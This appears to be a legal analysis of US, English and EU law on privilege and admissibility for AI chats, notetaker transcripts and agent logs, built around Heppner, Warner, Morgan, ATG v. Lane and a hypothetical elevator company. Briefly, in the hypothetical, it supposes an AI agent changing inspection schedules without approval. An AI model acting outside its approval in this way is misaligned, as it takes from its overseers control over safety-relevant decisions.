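Bradley Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, a financial company that went bankrupt in 2022. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defences. FBI agents seized his devices when they arrested him, and his lawyers told the government that the files on them included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

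In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege over documents that Heppner had created with Claude. He found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of the privilege, and perhaps all of them. Heppner's lawyers had claimed privilege because he had typed in information he learned from them, created the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

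**The communication must be between client and lawyer.** Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim. He answered commentators who had compared prompts to text typed into an online word processor by saying that using a word processor is not privileged in itself. He added that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

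Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He also cited Judge Stein's view, in the newspapers' case against OpenAI, that users have limited privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily share with a provider.

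**The purpose of getting legal advice.** Rakoff thought this element was closer, because the lawyers said Heppner had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But since he had acted on his own, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Its reply to prosecutors stated that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner, because an unprivileged document does not become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had waived privilege over any privileged information from his lawyers that he typed into Claude. A client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot could therefore lose protection for the lawyer's advice as well as for the chat. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, read the decision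 as covering only the chats, but the footnote could be read to cover the lawyer's advice too.

The work product claim failed too. Rakoff relied on appeals court decisions in his region that describe the doctrine's purpose as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, and they conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when Heppner wrote them, although they later affected it. Rakoff said he disagreed with a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in the same district, which had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction.

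The judge left open whether privilege could have applied if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude. Claude might then arguably have worked like an accountant or other skilled professional who assists a lawyer and whose conversations with the client can be privileged. This was a passing remark, and the lawyers' direction would not have changed Anthropic's privacy policy. A cautious lawyer would therefore give the instruction in writing and choose a service with stricter privacy terms.

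Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading the decision as a rule that using AI automatically waives privilege, because Rakoff applied ordinary principles to particular facts. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning also covers some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Better contract terms address only his point about confidentiality, since an employee who uses such a service without involving the legal department is still not talking to a lawyer.

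Rakoff suggested at the February hearing that the documents could cause problems if prosecutors used them at trial, according to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*. A jury convicted Heppner of four charges in May. Kelly (2026) reports in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that his sentencing, which was due on 21 October, has no new date and that he plans to appeal. An appeals court would consider the Claude ruling only if Heppner raised it, and it could leave the question undecided if the documents made no difference to the verdict.

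### People who act as their own lawyers

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan ruled the other way on work product. Sohyon Warner, who by then had no lawyer, was suing her former employer, the fuel-pump maker Gilbarco. The company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) denied that demand in *Warner v. Gilbarco*.

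Patti held that a person without a lawyer can claim work product protection, and that Warner had not waived it by using ChatGPT. Warner would have waived it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and Patti described generative AI programs as "tools, not persons". He agreed with Warner that the company's theory would destroy work product protection for documents drafted in almost any modern program. In the same order, he let the company withhold two reports of internal investigations, saying he would protect both sides' thinking.

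The decision supports AI users less than that language implies. Patti rejected most of the company's motion because it was late, and he also found the material irrelevant, or at most too marginal to justify the demand. He gave work product protection as an alternative reason.

In March, a federal court in Colorado examined the question more fully. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer V2X for discrimination, also represented himself. The company wanted to know which AI tool he was using, because he appeared to have uploaded documents it had marked confidential. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, held that work product protection applied to his use of AI, for several reasons:

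- The federal rule protects material prepared "by or for" a party, and its drafters extended it beyond lawyers in 1970.
- A person without a lawyer is both party and advocate, so there is no gap between client and lawyer of the kind that hurt Heppner.
- An AI provider is unlikely to give the material to an opponent unless legal process forces it to.
- Almost all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and people don't give up all privacy by using Gmail.

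Morgan still had to name the tool because he had not shown how its name would reveal his strategy. Roth and Wexler point out that the court's wider discussion was arguably unnecessary to the result, since V2X had asked only for the name. Other judges can more easily disregard reasoning that was not necessary to a court's decision.

Dominguez Braswell also barred either side from putting confidential material into an AI service unless a contract prohibited the provider from storing or using it for training, prohibited disclosure to others except where essential to the service, and let the user delete it. The user had to keep written proof of these terms. She acknowledged that this ruled out most free and cheap tools and so disadvantaged people without lawyers, who can seldom afford business accounts.

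### Is a chatbot an outsider or a tool?

A client who writes notes by hand to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer can claim attorney-client privilege over them, even in the region where Judge Rakoff sits. Rakoff treated Heppner's material differently because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of such notes with Claude. The ruling therefore depends heavily on whether typing something into Claude counts as sharing it.

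The best-known argument that using a chatbot does not count as disclosure to a third party comes from Elizabeth Guo, who criticised *Heppner* on the Harvard Law Review's blog in March 2026. As Roth and Wexler describe it, Guo compares a chatbot to a notepad and points to cases in which courts protected notes for a lawyer that clients kept in Google Docs or Google Slides. The courts did not treat Google as a third party to those communications, even though it stores the notes on its servers.

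Unlike a notepad, a chatbot answers questions. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's decision on the ground that generative AI takes part in a conversation. Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong, but they agree that a chatbot does more than store a client's thoughts. The client uses it to gain expertise, as with a human consultant. If courts treated it as a notepad, they might protect any legal question a client asked it in confidence, including questions that did nothing to help a lawyer advise the client.

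If a provider's access to a message, and its right to disclose it to the authorities, always destroyed confidentiality, clients would struggle to email their lawyers confidentially through an ordinary commercial account. Training is a better reason to treat chatbots differently from email, because a provider that trains on the text uses it for its own purposes. Roth and Wexler reply that the legal test is whether a client took reasonable steps to keep a secret, not whether the client read the provider's terms closely. They also think that training is unlikely to reveal incriminating details about an identified client to outsiders.

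Judges who agree that AI is a tool can still draw opposite conclusions about whether its output is protected. In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a Massachusetts dispute over the sale of a petrol station, the plaintiff's romantic partner uploaded documents to ChatGPT and used it to draft a response letter. According to Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026), the judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the chats and their output. Like Patti, the judge called AI a tool and not a person, but reasoned that because a tool has no thoughts, its output could not reveal the opinions of a lawyer or other representative, and so did not qualify for the strongest form of work product protection.

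Roth and Wexler would apply an existing test for people who help a client communicate with a lawyer, instead of asking whether a chatbot is an outsider or a tool. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended privilege to an accountant whose help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the lawyer's advice. The court saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer supplies and one the client brings. On that reasoning, a client could claim privilege for using a chatbot to organise events for a lawyer or put a problem into words the lawyer would understand, even if the lawyer had not instructed the client to use it.

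This approach fits the older cases better than Rakoff's emphasis on direction by a lawyer. But a client who types a question cannot know whether a judge will later consider it necessary. Courts already disagree about how strict the necessity requirement should be. One federal appeals court requires the helper to be nearly indispensable or serve a specialised purpose, and says convenience is not enough. Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner himself might have lost under the necessity test.

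### How the rulings divide

Later decisions mostly concern work product, and more of them favour protection than reject it.

| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the AI | Work product protection? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner*, federal court in Michigan, 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York, 17 February | A criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No |
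| *Morgan*, federal court in Colorado, 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but not for the tool's name |
| *Tate Group*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | A non-lawyer, in chats that a company withheld | Yes, such chats can qualify |
| *Assini*, New York state court, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Shealy*, Massachusetts state court, 16 June | The partner of a plaintiff with lawyers | No |
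| *Fontainebleau*, federal court in Florida, 21 October | A defendant | Possible, but only document by document |

In total, five rulings accept that the doctrine can cover a party's own AI material and two refuse protection, though there may be others. All seven come from trial courts, so none binds judges elsewhere. Only *Heppner* also depended on attorney-client privilege, so the five favourable rulings do not contradict that part of Rakoff's decision.

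Three of the five involve people without lawyers, whom Rakoff did not have to consider. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for their opponent's entire ChatGPT history connected with the case. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena, ruling that the logs were protected legal research and litigation work product. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* adds that Fischer declined to follow *Heppner* and adopted the Colorado reasoning. Midpage, which sells AI research software to lawyers, also concedes, in Rakoff's favour, that when the government is the opponent, a privacy policy allowing disclosure to government authorities makes it more likely that the material will reach the other side.

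*Tate Group* is harder to reconcile with *Heppner*, because a company normally has to appear in court through a lawyer. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that Judge Grant Dorfman read the withheld chats in private, then ruled that ChatGPT conversations a non-lawyer prepared because of expected litigation can be work product under Texas rules.

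In the Florida case, the defendant tried to protect every exchange with an AI platform, but the judge refused to grant blanket protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). Under the ruling, a party need not show that a lawyer directed the work, but must produce evidence that each document was prepared because of the litigation. This is a sensible way to apply the text of the federal rule, though it may not survive an appeal. Roth and Wexler cite a 1981 appeals court decision that excluded material prepared by a client from protection, and a federal judge in Alabama treated the same principle as settled law for the region that includes Florida.

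Even when the work-product doctrine applies, a party's own material gets much less protection than a lawyer's opinions and legal theories. In a federal civil case, an opponent can obtain the party's material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Prompts that reveal a lawyer's thinking, like those in the *Concord* case, are therefore easier to withhold.

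A claim of privilege doesn't stop investigators from seizing a chat. In *United States v. Kim*, a New York federal court refused in June 2026 to let a privilege claim block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. Judges usually deal with privilege after a seizure, for example by having a separate team remove protected material before prosecutors read the rest.

### Notetakers in meetings with lawyers

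Courts do not appear to have decided whether using an AI notetaker to record a client's meeting with a lawyer waives privilege. The notetaker cases so far are mainly about consent to recording. The chatbot rulings and the older law on helpers suggest the questions a judge would ask.

**Is the vendor a necessary agent?** The presence of a lawyer's clerk or secretary does not destroy privilege, and the company can argue that an AI notetaker does the same job. An opponent would reply that a lawyer can take notes by hand, so the software is merely convenient. That reply could succeed where courts require an agent to be nearly indispensable.

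The company can also argue from Roth and Wexler's distinction between storing a client's thoughts and supplying expertise. Software that only transcribes is closer to Google Docs than to Claude because it writes down what the client and lawyer said to each other, so it would need no special justification. *Heppner* is a poor match for a recorded meeting for the same reason. Heppner talked only to software, while the client in a meeting talks to a lawyer, so the element that Rakoff found decisive is present. The argument is weaker for a notetaker that answers participants' legal questions during the call.

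**What may the vendor do with the data?** A vendor that may use recordings for its own products looks less like a secretary and more like an outsider. The Colorado conditions on training, disclosure and deletion are a useful checklist for the contract, although Dominguez Braswell wrote them to protect an opponent's confidential documents, not to decide privilege. A right to keep "de-identified" data also matters, because a transcript can reveal legal advice without naming anyone.

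Courts have made similar judgments about older technology, based on who could be expected to see or hear the communication. Midpage contrasts two cases. In a federal case, a client lost privilege by talking on a prison phone that he knew was recorded. In a New Jersey case, an employee kept privilege for emails to a lawyer. The employee had used a work laptop, but the emails were in a personal, password-protected account.

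**Who receives the summary?** Distributing the summary is probably the riskiest step for privilege, because it involves people as well as software. Within a company, privilege generally survives when legal advice goes to employees who need it for their work. Many notetakers send the summary to everyone on the calendar invitation, which may include outsiders who left early or never attended.

**Is legal advice mixed with business?** Many courts ask whether getting legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, though in 2014 one federal appeals court asked only whether it was one of the significant purposes. A judge can divide a transcript by the minute and black out the legal part. An AI summary is harder to divide because the model may combine an engineer's estimate and a lawyer's warning in one sentence.

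Bar associations, which publish opinions on lawyers' professional duties, have addressed these tools sooner than the courts. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6 covers AI that records, transcribes and summarises conversations with clients. It tells lawyers to get the client's consent before recording, even though New York law lets one participant record a call without telling the others. It also says they should consider whether recording is wise, understand how the tool handles confidential information, and check the accuracy of anything they rely on. If the client wants to use a notetaker, the lawyer should explain the risks.

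The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the representation into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

These ethics opinions govern lawyer discipline. A judge deciding a privilege claim doesn't have to follow them, but they can still support the claim. Roth and Wexler note that most state ethics opinions let lawyers use online storage if they take reasonable steps to keep client information secure, and a lawyer who took the recommended precautions can cite those precautions as evidence that the meeting was meant to be confidential.

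### The elevator company's last 15 minutes

The company has a reasonably good claim to attorney-client privilege for the last 15 minutes if the discussion was mainly about its legal duty to warn customers. The claim is weaker for any remarks about how much a warning would cost or how customers would react.

The notetaker's presence alone would probably not destroy that claim if the contract barred the vendor from using the recording for its own purposes. The email to the supplier's engineer is a bigger problem. The engineer had left before the lawyer joined, which suggests that the company meant to keep the advice private, but the company's own software then sent the advice to the engineer.

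In many states, courts decide whether such an email waived the privilege partly by considering whether the company took reasonable precautions and how quickly it corrected the mistake. The company could argue that nobody chose to send the advice. The passenger would answer that the company chose the software and left automatic distribution on. The company would have a much better chance if it had asked the supplier the next morning to delete the transcript than if it had noticed the email only after the passenger sued. A federal judge can order that disclosures made in the lawsuit do not waive privilege, but that order would not cover an email sent months earlier.

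Federal courts apply federal rules on work product protection, even in cases based on state law. Sharing work product with a friendly outsider doesn't end the protection, but the supplier may become an adversary, since each company has a reason to blame the other if the sensor caused the injury. An agreement to pursue a shared legal interest could protect what they exchanged, but the company has no such agreement. In any case, the transcript of a routinely recorded meeting was probably never work product.

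The agent's log is a further risk because the agent read the notetaker's task list to change the inspection schedule. If that list included the item "legal recommends warning customers by Friday", the log may contain a copy of the lawyer's advice, in a system that maintenance staff and perhaps another vendor can read. Before handing over the log, the company needs to check what the agent read as well as what it did.

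The engineer who asked ChatGPT about the sensor that evening has no good claim to attorney-client privilege, because no lawyer was involved, or to work-product protection, because the engineer was not preparing for a lawsuit. Protection would be less certain if the service manager asked a chatbot about the company's liability after the accident. Rakoff's approach would leave that chat unprotected, while the Texas and Florida decisions might protect it as work product. The manager would do better to call the company's lawyer first.

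Privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. Even if the company can withhold the whole transcript, the passenger's lawyer can question the engineers under oath about what they knew last spring.

### English and European law

English law has two similar protections. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client. Litigation privilege also covers communications with outsiders, if the dominant purpose of the communications is to conduct litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect. A client's chat with a chatbot, without a lawyer involved, fits legal advice privilege poorly. Whether litigation privilege could cover it would depend partly on the same disputed question of whether the chatbot is an outsider or a tool.

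In a 2026 decision about lawyers' professional conduct, England's Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT, as opposed to a closed one, places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The tribunal was not deciding a disputed privilege claim, and its remark is overstated, because OpenAI does not publish what users upload. English courts also recognise that a person can share a privileged document with someone in confidence, for a limited purpose, and still withhold it from everyone else. That principle should help a client whose notetaker vendor has promised secrecy.

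In a European Commission competition investigation, the elevator company could not withhold the last 15 minutes as privileged, whether or not it used a notetaker, because its lawyer works in-house. The EU's highest court held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that internal communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in such investigations.

### Should there be a privilege for conversations with AI?

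OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Legislatures could create one, and in principle so could a federal judge, because Rule 501 leaves most federal privilege law to the courts. The Supreme Court used that power in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) to recognise a privilege for psychotherapy, reasoning that the interests it served outweighed the need for the evidence.

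Supporters can point to people who have nobody else to ask. Roth and Wexler describe public defenders who refused new cases because they were overloaded, and people accused of minor crimes who must decide without a lawyer whether to plead guilty. If prosecutors can read such a defendant's questions to a chatbot, they may learn the defence strategy before trial. A defendant whose lawyer asked the chatbot the same questions would not face that risk.

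Ira Robbins, whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* Rakoff quoted, objects to such a privilege because a chatbot has no licence, owes no professional duties and cannot face discipline. Robbins also argues that because people ask chatbots about everything from recipes to crimes, judges would have to sort the protected conversations from the rest after the fact. Limiting the privilege to legal or medical questions would reduce the loss of evidence, but judges would still have to do that sorting.

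The case for a chatbot privilege depends largely on whether it would change what people say. One common justification for privilege is that courts lose little evidence, because clients would not make the damaging statements without it. That reasoning is weak for chatbots at present. Dominguez Braswell cited research finding that people readily tell chatbots sensitive things, often without understanding what happens to the information. A new privilege would therefore keep from courts many conversations that people would have had anyway. The argument for it would be stronger if cases like *Heppner* made users more guarded.

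A privilege for AI conversations could keep important evidence out of court. Roth and Wexler give the example of a suspect in Florida killings who asked ChatGPT how to conceal the crime. The existing exception for communications that further a crime or fraud would probably cover that case, but not every case. A broad privilege might have hidden Changhan Kim's exchanges about Krafton's earnout. Attorney-client privilege also continues after the client's death. If an AI privilege did the same, Suzanne Adams's estate might never see ChatGPT's messages to the son who killed her.

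Roth and Wexler would first apply the existing rules properly and create something new only if those prove inadequate. This order is better because the necessity test and the text of the work product rule already cover the most sympathetic users: clients preparing to talk to a lawyer, and people who have to prepare a case alone. However, this approach would not protect someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice with no lawyer and no lawsuit in prospect, such as a tenant wondering whether to withhold rent.

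## Can AI transcripts, summaries and logs be used as evidence at trial?

Suppose the passenger has obtained the first 45 minutes of the elevator company's transcript, the matching part of the AI summary and the agent log. The company's lawyers would try to keep the jury from seeing them, and the judge would apply evidence rules designed for letters, tapes and computer printouts. The log should be the easiest to admit and the summary the hardest.

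### Authentication

Under Rule 901, the passenger needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a record is what the passenger claims it is. How much is enough depends on the claim. If the passenger offers the transcript only as the file the notetaker produced, the company has little basis to object, because it handed over the file from its own account. The passenger needs more evidence to show that the transcript accurately records what the engineer said.

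The simplest proof is testimony from someone who attended the meeting that the transcript matches what they heard. If nobody remembers, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the passenger describe the process that made the record and show that it produces an accurate result. Someone from the notetaker's vendor could explain the software, but the company would then ask about the high error rates of such software in real office meetings. The judge might still admit the transcript, because the standard is low and the jury can take errors into account. If the recording survives, a colleague who knows the engineer's voice can identify it, which would settle a dispute over a speaker label.

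Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since 2017, let a party use a written certificate instead of a live witness if the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect the record. A certificate under Rule 902(13) covers how a system works. For example, the engineer who runs the agent software could certify that it automatically writes an entry whenever the agent changes a file. Rule 902(14) covers copies. A technician calculates a hash value, a number derived from a file's contents, for both the original log and the copy. If the two values match, the files are almost certainly identical.

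Neither certificate proves that the contents are true. A matching hash shows that the transcript in court is identical to the one on the vendor's server, including any mistakes. It can't show whether anyone edited a log before the technician copied it, which is why tamper-evident logs are useful.

Software can now imitate a voice, so a party may also claim that a recording is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such claims but is holding it in reserve. A party alleging a deepfake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

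One reason to wait is that few judges have faced the problem. Of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey, 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Fakes are hard to detect, though, so there may have been others that nobody challenged. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts. The draft would be little help to the elevator company if it complained that the notetaker had dropped the word "didn't", because that is a transcription error, not a forgery.

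### Hearsay in what people said

The hearsay rule applies separately to each remark in a meeting transcript. The passenger can use the engineer's remark about last spring because a company employee made it about something within the scope of their job. The company can't use the same provision for remarks that help it, so if another engineer said at the meeting that the sensor had passed its tests, the company would normally have to call that engineer as a witness.

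Rule 106 gives the company some protection against selective quotation. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require that any other part the jury should in fairness consider be introduced at the same time, even if it is hearsay. If the engineer's next sentence was "but that was the old model", the company can insist that the jury hear it straight away.

Remarks aren't hearsay when the passenger uses them for something other than proving that they're true. For example, if the service manager read customer complaints aloud, the passenger could use that part of the transcript to show that the company had received a warning, whether or not the complaints were true.

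A transcript may not fall under the hearsay exception for business records, though companies often assume it does. Rule 803(6) requires regular record-keeping and information supplied by someone with knowledge at about the time of the events. A notetaker that runs at every meeting meets the first requirement. But the exception relies on employees having a duty to report accurately, and people in meetings guess, joke and argue. The supplier's engineer has no duty to keep the elevator company's records. The opponent can also defeat the exception by showing that the source of the information or the way the record was prepared makes it untrustworthy. A judge might therefore accept the list of agreed tasks as a business record and exclude the discussion that led to it.

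A transcript can also substitute for a witness's memory. Under Rule 803(5), a lawyer may read a record to the jury if the witness once knew the facts, can no longer recall them well, and made or approved an accurate record while the facts were fresh in their mind. Few people check an AI transcript after a meeting, but this rule would be much easier to use if the witness had corrected the transcript the next morning.

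### Hearsay and text that software wrote

A stenographer's transcript of a meeting contains the speakers' statements and the stenographer's own assertion that these were their words. An automatic transcript lacks that second layer of hearsay, because only a person can make a statement under Rule 801. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a Google Earth image that showed where border agents had arrested a man. A pin and coordinates that the program placed automatically were not hearsay, though a pin that a person had placed and labelled would have been. The court treated possible malfunctions as a matter for authentication.

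The result is odd, since the output of unsupervised software faces one fewer obstacle to admission than a careful stenographer's transcript. It also makes agent logs easier to use as evidence. A log entry showing that the agent changed the inspection interval from twelve months to six at a particular time is not hearsay, whichever side offers it. The company can therefore use its log to show that it responded to the fault, although it can't use its engineers' reassuring remarks in the same way.

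Other parts of the log are harder to use as evidence. If a technician typed "door 4 inspected, no fault" and the agent copied the note, the assertion is still a person's, so the company would need the business records exception. If the log contains the notetaker's account of an engineer's remark, the passenger must show that the hearsay rule does not bar the engineer's words. The agent may also have written a reason for the change, such as "the sensors have failed repeatedly". No person asserted that, but it is poor proof that the sensors failed, because the agent had only read a summary. Rule 403 would let the judge exclude the sentence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its probative value.

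The company might also argue that a safety improvement shouldn't count against it. Rule 407 keeps out many improvements as proof of negligence, but only if they were made after the injury, and the agent changed the schedule four months before it.

### When the recording is required

Rule 1002, often called the best evidence rule, requires the original when a party wants to prove the content of a writing or recording. The rule doesn't stop an engineer from testifying about a meeting from memory, even if a perfect recording exists, because the testimony is about the conversation rather than the recording. But a transcript that software made from a recording is evidence of what the recording contains, so a party that wants to rely on the transcript should produce the recording. Courts often let jurors follow a transcript while they listen to the recording, and tell them to rely on what they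 hear if the two differ.

If the notetaker transcribed the meeting live and never saved the audio, there is no recording to produce, so the stored transcript is the original. Under Rule 1001, an accurate printout of it is also an original.

When a recording did exist but is gone, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of its content unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed the recording in bad faith. The passenger could use the transcript after the company's notetaker deleted the audio. The company could also use it if the deletion was routine, but not if a manager had erased the recording to hide what was on it. Whichever side offered it, the jury would have to compare the transcript with people's memories to decide whether the engineer said "didn't".

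### Why the summary is hardest to admit

Suppose the AI summary reads, "Engineering confirmed that the sensor failed last spring and that no action was taken." A language model inferred that sentence from a transcript that may already have been wrong, and no engineer said it. The passenger would be asking the jury to treat the model's wording as the engineer's admission.

Courts have long been wary of paraphrases, even when people make them. In *United States v. Almonte* (1992), a federal appeals court in New York held that a third party's characterisation of what a witness said does not count as the witness's own earlier statement unless the witness endorsed it. A lawyer who confronted the engineer with the summary would have the same problem, because the engineer could truthfully answer "I never said that" even if the summary captured the general idea.

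The passenger could try to authenticate the summary as the result of an accurate process, but a language model can produce different summaries of the same meeting. A memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discusses *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case in which a court in Saratoga County, New York, faced this problem. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages and could not remember the prompt or identify the sources Copilot had used. When the court repeatedly entered the same prompt into Copilot, it got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence that the tool was reliable. An AI summary usually has the same weaknesses, because few notetakers show users the vendor's instructions to the model.

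Rule 1006 allows a summary to prove the content of material too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently, if the other side can inspect the originals. An hour of talk isn't long enough to qualify, so the rule doesn't solve the problem. It suits the agent log much better. The passenger could offer a chart of how often the agent changed a schedule without approval across the log's four million entries. The log itself would have to be admissible, and a witness would have to explain how the chart was made.

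That explanation could be difficult if AI prepared the chart. In an article quoted in the same memorandum, Feigenson and Carney argue that under current rules, a party offering an AI summary of voluminous data as evidence needs a witness who can explain why the summary is accurate. They expect judges to be less strict about charts that only help the jury follow other evidence. Rule 107 now covers such illustrative aids, which are not evidence and normally don't go into the jury room.

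The passenger has easier ways to use the meeting summary. If the service manager forwarded it with the message "agreed, please action", the company arguably adopted it as its own statement, and the hearsay rule would not exclude it. The passenger can also offer it to show what its readers were told, whether or not the engineer really confirmed the failure. The relevant facts would then be that the managers received a written warning and that the agent changed the schedule after reading the task list.

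### The minutes and the AI transcripts in *ATG v. Lane*

The clearest example so far of AI transcripts at trial is *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Lane* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over the board of Empery Digital. Empery owned Bitcoin, and by January 2026 its shares were worth only 73% as much as its holdings. ATG, a fund that had bought more than 10% of the company, wanted to replace its directors. The trial opinion of 28 August drew on both the official minutes and AI-generated transcripts of board meetings. A ruling on deleted messages followed five days later.

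In early February, the board adopted a rights plan, a defence that discourages any investor from buying more than a set share of a company, here 12.5%. According to the minutes, the board concluded that the plan would protect stockholders while Empery worked to raise its share price closer to the value of its Bitcoin. In the AI transcripts, chairman Ryan Lane told the directors that the limit would make it "not worth it" for ATG to put up candidates. He also called the plan "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position".

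The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since directors can believe that keeping their seats is good for stockholders. But a reader of the minutes would not have learned that the chairman presented the plan as a way for directors to keep their seats.

Will quoted the remarks in the factual background and cited Lane's trial testimony beside them. The trial did not decide whether the rights plan was lawful. The board had ended the plan in July, and Will postponed ruling on ATG's claim for legal fees over it and on other challenges to the board's defences. The remark about the board's position could matter more in that later decision.

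The trial was about the board's 26 March rejection of ATG's candidates. The board rejected them mainly because it suspected ATG of secretly working with another investor, Tice Brown, and because ATG had not disclosed a bet against the price of Bitcoin. According to the AI transcript of that meeting, Lane told the directors that ATG and Brown might be acting together, though he did not "know it to be true", and that this "narrative" was a powerful part of the rejection. A footnote quotes a comment that the rejection letter "threw [in] the kitchen sink".

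These passages helped both sides, because they suggest that the board's suspicion was real and also that the board was looking for reasons to reject the candidates. Will did not need to choose between those readings. She ruled for ATG because Empery's bylaws did not require the disclosures the board said were missing, and because the board could have put its concerns to the stockholders instead of taking ATG's candidates off the ballot. The transcripts added detail about the board's motives, but the result would probably have been the same without them.

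The opinion does not show that anyone challenged the transcripts' reliability. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) notes that they were joint trial exhibits and that Will cited them alongside testimony without qualification. There was little reason to dispute hearsay, because Lane was a defendant and ATG was using his own words against him. Will was also deciding the case without a jury. The opinion is therefore good evidence of how damaging an AI transcript can be, but weak authority on whether a court must admit one over an objection.

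An objection might have had some basis. Will described the exhibit from the March meeting as "AI-generated notes" in one footnote and as a transcript elsewhere. If it was a set of notes, some of the words she quoted could have been the software's paraphrase. She also had to correct the spelling of Brown's first name in a quotation from another set of AI notes.

Sidley worries that directors will speak less freely if every hypothetical and devil's advocate question goes into a transcript. That could happen, but the lines that hurt Empery's board were the chairman's reasons for a decision, which minutes are also supposed to record.

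### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 707 was meant to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702, the reliability rule for expert testimony, by offering AI output without an expert. For example, a police officer who knows nothing about a face-recognition program might testify that it picked out the defendant.

The version of proposed Rule 707 published in August 2025 (reproduced in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025) covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have been subject to Rule 702 if it had come from a witness. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability standards. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

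Groups that usually take opposite sides in court both disliked the wording of proposed Rule 707. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a bar association known for representing injured claimants, considered the rule too broad (*Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually supports business, similarly objected that "machine-generated", taken literally, would cover any computer printout. It also feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, which might happen if parties saw it as permission to do without an expert.

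Others objected to borrowing the standards for human experts. Testimony that U.S. Courts published for a January hearing included a request for a rule "custom-made for its purpose", so that judges would not have to adapt the language of Rule 702 to models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, replied that it would make no sense to judge the same AI by one standard when an expert testifies and by another when none does. This is a strong answer, and cases like *Weber* suggest that judges can apply the existing standard to AI without much trouble.

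The Justice Department argued in a letter that the proposed Rule 707 "would serve little purpose" because existing rules apply, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to answer some of these complaints. The new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone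 can reproduce or audit the output. This would have given a company that wanted to rely on its AI agent's conclusions a reason to keep good logs.

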